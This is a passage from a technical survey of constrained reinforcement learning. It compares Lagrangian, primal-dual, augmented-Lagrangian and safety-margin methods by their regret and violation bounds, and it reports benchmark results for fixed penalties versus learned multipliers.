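Two newer papers also prevent episodes under the budget from offsetting episodes over it. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026), the multiplier's update accumulates only positive estimated violations, which gives bounds of order √K on regret and positive violation. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) recompute the weight from scratch in every round, searching for the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost down to the budget. If the cost jumps past the budget at that weight, the learner mixes the policies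 from either side of the jump so that the estimated cost equals the budget. With known costs and no exploration, this method would immediately find the optimum of the two-action example, with a weight of 1 and the fast action chosen 30% of the time.

Pandit and colleagues tested their method on choosing controllers for a drone and a building, and report six to nine times less positive violation than with methods that let the weight depend on past signed violations. But the method applies only to problems with one decision per round, where the current choice doesn't affect future states.

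### A safety margin that shrinks

The K^0.93 and √K bounds still allow the total violation to grow without limit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) introduces FlexDOME, an algorithm that combines regularisation with a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the learner collects data. FlexDOME keeps the total positive violation constant up to logarithmic factors, and its last policy converges to the optimum. It learns the model and does not need a known safe policy, but it uses ζ to set the range of the multiplier.

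Signed violation only requires the total margin over all episodes to cover the total error, but positive violation requires each episode's margin to cover that episode's own error. FlexDOME therefore shrinks the margin no faster than the bound on the error. Once the margin exceeds this bound, later episodes add nothing to the violation.

The drawback is a positive regret of order K^(5/6), compared with √K for the method by Stradi and colleagues. For example, suppose the margin in episode k of the two-action example is 0.3 × k^(−1/6), and the learner otherwise plays optimally. After a million episodes, the margin is still 0.03, and the total reward lost is about 36,000, or 12% of the 300,000 that the optimum would earn. That loss is probably worth accepting if each violation does lasting harm. But the near-constant violation could still be large, because the bound leaves out factors that depend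 on the size of the problem.

In the paper's comparison of online methods, the methods whose last policy converges have larger regret bounds. CPD-PO, the algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, and an earlier method that requires a known safe policy both have regret bounds of order √K, but neither has a guarantee for the last policy. The three methods whose last policy converges have bounds of order K^0.93 for Müller and colleagues, K^(6/7) for the uniform-PAC algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues, and K^(5/6) for FlexDOME.

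### Faster convergence when the model is known

Other recent methods search for a single good policy without limiting constraint violations during the search. They suit a planner with a known model, because they assume that policies can be evaluated exactly. Their convergence rates are given in policy updates or gradient evaluations, not samples from the environment.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. For one cost constraint and a penalty parameter β, the policy maximises

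R(π) − (β/2) [C(π) − b + λ/β]₊²

plus a constant that depends only on λ and β. In the two-action example with β = 1 and λ = 1, this whole expression equals 0.3 − ½(p − 0.3)², which has its only maximum at p = 0.3. The penalty thus breaks the tie that makes λ* useless on its own.

The method doesn't require λ* in advance. It starts with λ = 0. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current λ and adds β/2 times the excess cost to λ. In the example, the probability of fast is 1 in the first round, then 0.95, 0.625, 0.463 and 0.381. From the second round on, the excess halves each time, so the tenth policy has p = 0.3025. All these policies are slightly over budget, which relaxed feasibility allows.

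Each round is harder than an ordinary MDP because the penalty depends on the square of the total cost. At a policy with cost C(π), the effective weight on cost is λ + β(C(π) − b), or 0 if this is negative, so the combined reward changes as the policy improves. The paper proves that on the order of 1/ε² rounds and 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations give a final policy within ε of the optimum, for any number of constraints. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* points out that this result requires a positive probability of starting in every state, which for a driver would include the middle of a skid.

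The dual descent methods in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* do not need this assumption. They add entropy to the reward, find a nearly optimal policy for the current multiplier λ, and then change λ slightly. Szepesvári criticised updating the policy faster than the multiplier, but the entropy term makes this approach work. At the end, the methods fix λ and solve the regularised problem once more to obtain a single stochastic policy.

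With a full inner loop for each multiplier, this takes on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Solving each inner problem accurately is cumbersome, so Lu and colleagues also analyse a version that makes only one policy update per multiplier update. That version takes on the order of 1/ε⁵ evaluations, or 1/ε^3.5 if the program solves the first inner problem accurately. With an accurate first solution and n policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ⁿ, which is about 2.2 when n = 4.

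For ε = 0.1, these rates give 100 evaluations with a full inner loop, about 3,200 with a good start and single updates, and 100,000 without the good start. The augmented Lagrangian method's rate gives a million. These numbers omit constants. They are also for discounted problems, so they are only roughly comparable with the ten billion updates for the episodic method by Müller and colleagues. A learner that has to estimate each policy's reward and cost from data would need many samples per evaluation.

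### The remedies compared

In the table, "current policy" means that the program can discard earlier policies. Methods that learn an unknown model also have to store their estimates of it.

| Remedy | Output | Memory | Guarantee | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Random draw from all policies | Every distinct policy | Average reward and cost within ε | The policy drawn may be far over budget |
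| Averaged occupancy measures | One stochastic policy | One total per state-action pair | Same expected reward and cost as the mixture under the model used | Needs a model and a finite problem |
| Multiplier in the state | Policy plus a rule for updating λ | One policy and one number per constraint | Long-run cost within budget with probability 1, expected reward within ηB²/2 of the optimum | Never settles on one policy for the original states, and has to measure costs in use |
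| Regularised primal-dual | Last policy | Current policy and multipliers | ε⁻¹⁰ updates with a known model; positive regret and violation of order K^0.93 with an unknown one | Very slow rates |
| Penalty on the excess only | A policy for each episode | Current policy and multipliers | Positive regret and violation of order √K, unknown model | Needs ζ, and no guarantee for the last policy |
| Shrinking safety margin | Last policy | Current policy and multipliers | Near-constant positive violation and positive regret of order K^(5/6), unknown model | Needs ζ and gives up reward |
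| Augmented Lagrangian | Last policy | Current policy and multipliers | ε⁻⁶ gradient evaluations, known model | Hard inner problem, and every state must be a possible start |
| Dual descent with entropy | Last policy | Current policy and multipliers | ε⁻² gradient evaluations with an inner loop, ε⁻⁵ or ε^(−3.5) without, known model | Assumes exact evaluation of policies |

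## Large state spaces: what holds with linear models and neural networks

Most of the bounds so far grow with S, the number of states. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels can take about 10^29,592 values, and a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so for such problems these bounds guarantee nothing useful. Computation becomes impractical at far smaller S. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) left the safe-exploration algorithm DOPE out of a test with only 100 states, three actions and four steps, because its linear programme would have had 120,000 variables and even more constraints. The matrices would have had over 10 billion entries.

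A learner in a large state space has to apply what it learned in some states to states it has never visited. Theorists usually make this possible by assuming a linear model.

### Replacing states with features

A linear CMDP describes each state-action pair by d numbers, its features φ₁(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a), which the learner knows. Rewards and costs are weighted sums of the features, and so are the transition probabilities:

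P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) μ_d(s′)

The learner does not know the functions μ₁, …, μ_d. In the simplest case, each is a probability distribution over next states, and the features of every state-action pair are non-negative and add up to 1. The next-state distribution for any action in any state is then a weighted average of these d distributions, with the features as weights.

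Let V(s′) be the expected later cost from state s′. Multiplying the equation by V(s′) and summing over s′ gives

Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = φ₁(s, a) w₁ + … + φ_d(s, a) w_d, with wᵢ = Σ μᵢ(s′) V(s′)

The learner therefore needs only d weights per step to predict later costs under a given policy, however many states there are. If two manoeuvres lead to later costs of 2 and 5, a 70:30 blend of them leads to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, even in a state the learner has never seen.

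The learner can also judge its uncertainty about unvisited states. It replaces the bonus of 1/√n after n visits with √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past observations. This bonus is small when the past data cover similar combinations of features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, then d = SA and the bonus is 1/√(n+1), so finite problems are a special case.

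The theorems require the features to be known in advance and the linear equations to hold exactly. Such features are rarely available when the input is camera images.

### Keeping every episode within the budget

Kitamura and colleagues present OPSE-LCMDP as the first algorithm for linear CMDPs that keeps every episode within the budget, has regret of order √K and runs in polynomial time. It handles one constraint and needs a known safe baseline. Because d now denotes the number of features, ξ denotes the baseline's margin below the budget.

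For any multiplier λ, the algorithm can compute a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to

exp([optimistic reward + exploration bonus − λ × pessimistic cost] / κ)

The reward and cost are totals from the current step to the end of the episode, and κ is a small entropy weight. Before each episode, the algorithm chooses a policy as follows:

1. It computes the pessimistic cost of the policy for the largest λ allowed. If even this exceeds the budget, it plays the baseline.
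2. Otherwise, it tries λ = 0 and plays that policy if its pessimistic cost is within the budget.
3. If not, it searches between the two values by bisection. It tests the midpoint, moves the upper end there if the policy passes and the lower end if it fails, and repeats. It then plays the policy at the upper end, which has passed the test.

The learner switches between the baseline and an optimistic policy. Only the regret proof uses a mixture of the baseline and the optimal policy.

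In the two-action example with known costs and κ = 0.1, a bisection search over λ from 0 to 2 tests the values 1, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. After eight tests, the upper end is 1.086, where the policy chooses fast with probability 0.297. Without the entropy term, the search would converge to the jump at λ = 1, and the policy at the upper end would be "always safe".

With exact values, the cost of the softmax policy falls steadily as λ rises. With estimated values, the cost estimate may not fall steadily. This doesn't endanger safety, because the learner plays only policies that pass the test and, with high probability, the pessimistic cost is at least the true cost.

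The search can need many halvings because a small change in λ may have a large effect on the estimated cost. Kitamura and colleagues show that the estimated cost changes by at most order (KH)^H per unit of λ, so about H log₂(KH) halvings are enough, up to further logarithmic terms. For H = 10 steps and K = 1 million episodes, that is about 230 halvings. They compare this with an earlier linear algorithm by Ghosh and coworkers, which allows constraint violations and needs computation of order K^H, or 10⁶⁰ for the same numbers. The computation for each test in OPSE-LCMDP grows polynomially with d, H and A but does not depend on S.

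The regret is at most of the order

H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/ξ² + H⁴√(d⁵K)/ξ

The first term matches the bound for a standard algorithm without constraints, the second accounts for the baseline episodes, and the third is the added loss from acting cautiously. With d = H = 10 and ξ = 1, the second term is 10 million and the third is 3.2 million × √K. An episode can lose at most 10, so for roughly the first 100 billion episodes the bound exceeds the largest possible total loss and is uninformative.

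Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether the factor 1/ξ in the third term is necessary, but note that all existing safe algorithms have it. The later lower bound by Zuo and Stradi suggests that some dependence on the margin is unavoidable, although their bound uses the largest margin of any policy instead of the baseline's. It is also unclear whether the extra factor of dH² in the third term, compared with the first, is necessary. With several constraints, λ would be a vector, which bisection cannot search directly. The proof also requires every episode to start in the same state.

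In tests on three kinds of small problem, averaged over ten runs, OPSE-LCMDP never violated the constraint and stopped using the baseline after about 10,000 episodes. The algorithm by Ghosh and coworkers kept violating the constraint. But Kitamura and colleagues chose the bonuses by hand. In two of the problems they multiplied the bonuses by 1 or 2, whereas the theorem uses multipliers of order dH, which is at least 20 in those problems. The safety proof therefore doesn't cover these runs.

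### A single final policy with function approximation

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) seek a different guarantee in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. Their learner may exceed the budget during training, but its last policy must be nearly optimal and nearly feasible. They start from the regularised primal-dual method of Müller and colleagues, which damps oscillation, and change how it stores values and policies.

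Linear regression with an optimism bonus replaces a table of transition probabilities for estimating values. Storing the policy is harder. Each update multiplies the old action probabilities by exp(ηQ), where Q is the latest value estimate, so after a thousand updates the policy depends on a thousand estimates. Tran and colleagues instead fit a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features, and store only the weights. They fit the differences between actions' scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the policy unchanged.

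Tran and colleagues also improve the dependence on the error ε. Müller and colleagues let the cap on the multiplier grow as 1/ε and shrink the regularisation weight τ as ε². Tran and colleagues show that a fixed cap of 2H log(eA)/ζ, where ζ is the Slater constant, always exceeds the regularised multiplier. The excess cost at the regularised solution is then τ times that multiplier, so τ only has to shrink in proportion to ε. When the learner reuses all past episodes and the fit is exact, halving the error takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many episodes instead of 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

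With one constraint, an exact fit and d features for both values and policies, the number of episodes is of the order

(d³ + d²) H¹⁶ / (ζ⁶ε⁶)

For d = 6, H = 4, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.5, this is 7 × 10¹³, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A version that discards old data and collects a fresh batch for each update needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε¹⁰.

If the policy class cannot represent the updates exactly, some error remains however much data the learner collects. If the fitting error is e, the bound on this remaining error is of order H^(5/3)(e/ζ)^(1/3). For H = 4, ζ = 1 and e = 0.001, the bound is about 1, out of a possible total of 4. Reducing the bound to 0.5 would require a fitting error one-eighth as large.

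The theorems assume that the set of actions is finite and that some policy stays strictly within every budget. They also assume either a linear CMDP or a known class of functions that contains every value function the learner might have to fit. For a general function class, measures of its complexity replace d.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a problem with ten states, six actions, four steps and six features. Each run made 15,000 policy updates, with either one new episode or 32,000 fresh ones per update. They measured how far the policy's constrained total varied during the last 2,000 updates, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of values. The medians over 30 runs were:

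| Data used for each update | Regularised | Unregularised |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh batch | 0.0027 | 0.2234 |
| All past episodes | 0.0068 | 0.1790 |

Regularisation clearly damps the oscillation here. A narrow band shows that the policy has settled, but the settled policy may still exceed the budget. The test also has only ten states, so it provides little evidence about large problems.

### Which assumptions neural networks break

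A neural network learns its own features, so it can work with images and continuous states for which nobody has a linear model. Several parts of the theory fail for neural networks, which Tran and colleagues leave to future work.

Many proofs assume that, for a fixed λ, the learner finds the policy that maximises reward minus λ times cost. Neural training does not guarantee this. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained several constrained versions of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block past hazards. PPO is a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Tightening that limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods to about 81, from between 25 and 34. The policies trained with the looser limit were therefore far from the maximum, for a reason unrelated to the cost constraint.

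Algorithms that explore safely also need confidence bounds that hold for all relevant states and actions at once. In a linear model, these bounds are computed from fixed features, but a neural network's features change during training, so the same calculation no longer guarantees that the true cost lies within the bounds. Common neural methods instead adjust the multiplier based on the average cost of recent episodes, which gives no protection in situations missing from those episodes.

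Strong duality can fail too, because a network may be unable to represent the average of two policies. In the motorway example, suppose joining the motorway has a cost of 1, overtaking there has a reward of 1, and a very limited network has to use the same probability p for both decisions. The expected cost is then p and the expected reward is p². With a budget of 0.3, the best such policy has p = 0.3 and an expected reward of 0.09. For any weight λ, p² − λp is largest at p = 0 or p = 1, so no fixed weight makes p = 0.3 optimal, even as part of a tie. The dual problem's value is 0.3, which leaves a gap of 0.21. A policy with separate probabilities could get the full 0.3 by joining with probability 0.3 and always overtaking. Real networks are much more flexible, but the proof of strong duality still doesn't automatically apply to them.

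### The best fixed weight against learned multipliers

Despite these gaps, engineers train neural policies with both fixed weights and learned multipliers. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot problems. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last, and selected the best weight for each cost limit. They compared it with two ways of learning λ:

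- The gradient update adds a step size times the excess cost to λ, as in the primal-dual methods described earlier.
- The PID update, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, introduced to reduce oscillation, sets λ to a weighted sum of the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest rise in cost.

The table shows return / cost for the four navigation tasks, averaged over ten training runs and the last 5% of 35 million steps. Costs above the limit are in bold.

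| Task and cost limit | Best fixed weight | Gradient | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / **27.5** |
| Button, 10 | 0.3 / **11.4** | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / **15.6** |
| Push, 10 | 0.9 / **11.9** | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / **10.7** |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 / **25.5** | 22.8 / **25.5** | 24.7 / **30.8** |
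| Button, 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / **26.7** | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push, 25 | 5.0 / **28.1** | 4.4 / **25.4** | 5.5 / 20.4 |

The fixed weight and PID each met the limit in four of the eight cases, and the gradient update met it in five. The gradient update exceeded the limit by at most 1.8, while PID exceeded it by up to 17.5. Among methods that met the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in three cases, PID in three and the fixed weight in one. In the remaining case, no method met the limit.

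Many differences in return are small compared with the variation between runs. On Circle with a limit of 10, for example, the fixed weight's return is 1.0 higher than the gradient update's, but the standard deviations are 3.4 and 5.3. The PID results also depend on the settings. Spoor and colleagues gave the rise in cost a weight of zero, which removes the part meant to anticipate violations. They weighted the accumulated excess by 0.0001, so an excess of 17 per update would take almost 600 updates to raise λ by 1 through that term. This slow response may explain why PID stayed so far over the limit on Goal.

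An average over training runs has the same weakness as a mixture policy, because an engineer deploys the result of one run. On Circle with a limit of 25, PID's mean cost was 23.4, with a standard deviation of 6.6 between runs. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, about four runs in ten exceeded the limit. The average can also hide the jumps that the theory predicts. If some runs with a given weight produce cautious policies and others produce reckless ones, their average looks like an intermediate policy that no run produced.

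Spoor and colleagues state that training with the optimal fixed weight is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. This is the mistake discussed earlier, but their measurements don't depend on this claim.

### A plain penalty on a larger benchmark

Tomilin and colleagues tested eight methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25. They trained each method ten times for 500 million steps and evaluated the final policies over 128 episodes. The table counts the 24 combinations of task and level in which the mean cost was below the limit, and those in which the method also earned the highest reward:

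| Method | Treatment of cost | Within limit | Highest reward within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Gradient update of λ | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | PID update of λ | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty coefficient when the policy is over budget | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update while bounding the cost | 20 | 6 |

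Policies trained with learned multipliers stayed within the cost limit much more often than those trained with the plain penalty. But the plain penalty method, PPOCost, does not use the limit, so its result partly reflects how well its fixed weight suited each task. PPOLag, which learns its multiplier, stayed within the limit more often but failed to reach high rewards.

Of the other two methods, a version of Sauté RL, which tracks the remaining budget, stayed within the limit in six cases, and CRPO, which switches between improving reward and reducing cost, did so in 14. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods Tomilin and colleagues tried learned a meaningful policy from camera images, even when they ignored the cost.

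In their experiments, the 95% confidence interval on the final score narrowed from about ±90% of the mean with two runs to ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 runs, because training occasionally failed altogether.

### Sensitivity to the weight and the step size

A weight that works on one task may be useless on another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The return stayed above 75% of its value without a penalty up to a weight of 1 in a grid world, 10 for a simulated car and a running robot, and 30 on two other tasks. Changing the scale of the reward or cost would also change these numbers.

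Learning the multiplier λ removes the need to choose a fixed weight but requires a step size η, which can also be hard to choose. Raising λ from 0 to λ* with a gradient update requires a total excess cost of at least λ*/η. With λ* = 1 and η = 0.01, the learner has to exceed the cost limit by a total of 100 units before the penalty is strong enough. A larger step reduces this early excess but makes λ overshoot. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in the extreme case, where λ responds fully to each policy, it jumps between zero and its maximum. The paper proposes a smooth response instead.

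The evidence on step sizes is mixed. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that two methods with learned multipliers, PPOLag and RCPO, were sensitive to the step size and often trained unstably or balanced reward and safety poorly. Tomilin and colleagues, however, found that the cost of PPOLag and PPOPID stayed close to the limit under most settings. Their long training runs may have given even slow multipliers enough time to adjust.

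In a related problem, where a policy learns to imitate recorded behaviour, *OSIL* (2026) compared five penalty coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1 on one navigation task. Both the fixed-coefficient and adaptive versions were sensitive to their settings, but the adaptive version consistently produced policies with lower costs.

Final costs are a poor measure of violations during training. Stooke and colleagues attribute many of these violations to oscillation and overshoot in the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists with PID updates. The paper's controller reduced violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%, but these are the best cases, so the typical improvement is smaller.

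### Choosing between a fixed penalty and a learned multiplier

A fixed penalty is easy to add to existing training code, keeps the objective the same throughout training and discourages high-cost behaviour from the first update. It is reasonable when simulation takes little compute, the budget is unlikely to change and a small shortfall in reward is acceptable. But finding a good weight can take many training runs. Spoor and colleagues used 2,000 of their 2,480 runs to test 25 weights on eight tasks, with ten runs for each combination. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies that follow language instructions, avoids a fixed weight because the result depends on a hand-picked number and training can still favour high-reward behaviour that breaks the budget.

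*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier in a method for training language models with a fixed penalty. The penalty applies only to the amount by which a batch's mean cost exceeds the threshold, not to all cost. As with the similar penalty used by Stradi and colleagues, the coefficient has to be large enough but doesn't have to match one exact value.

Learned multipliers are more convenient than a fixed weight when the budget is given but the right weight is unknown. The experiments support using them to get close to a limit without searching for a new weight for each task. The experiments do not show that learned multipliers earn more reward than a carefully tuned weight, and neither approach reliably met the limit.

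An engineer therefore needs to test the policy they intend to deploy, whichever method produced it. Even if every episode's cost were at most 100, Hoeffding's inequality with 128 test episodes and 95% confidence would give a margin of about 11, so a measured average of 24 would be far from enough to certify that the policy meets a limit of 25.
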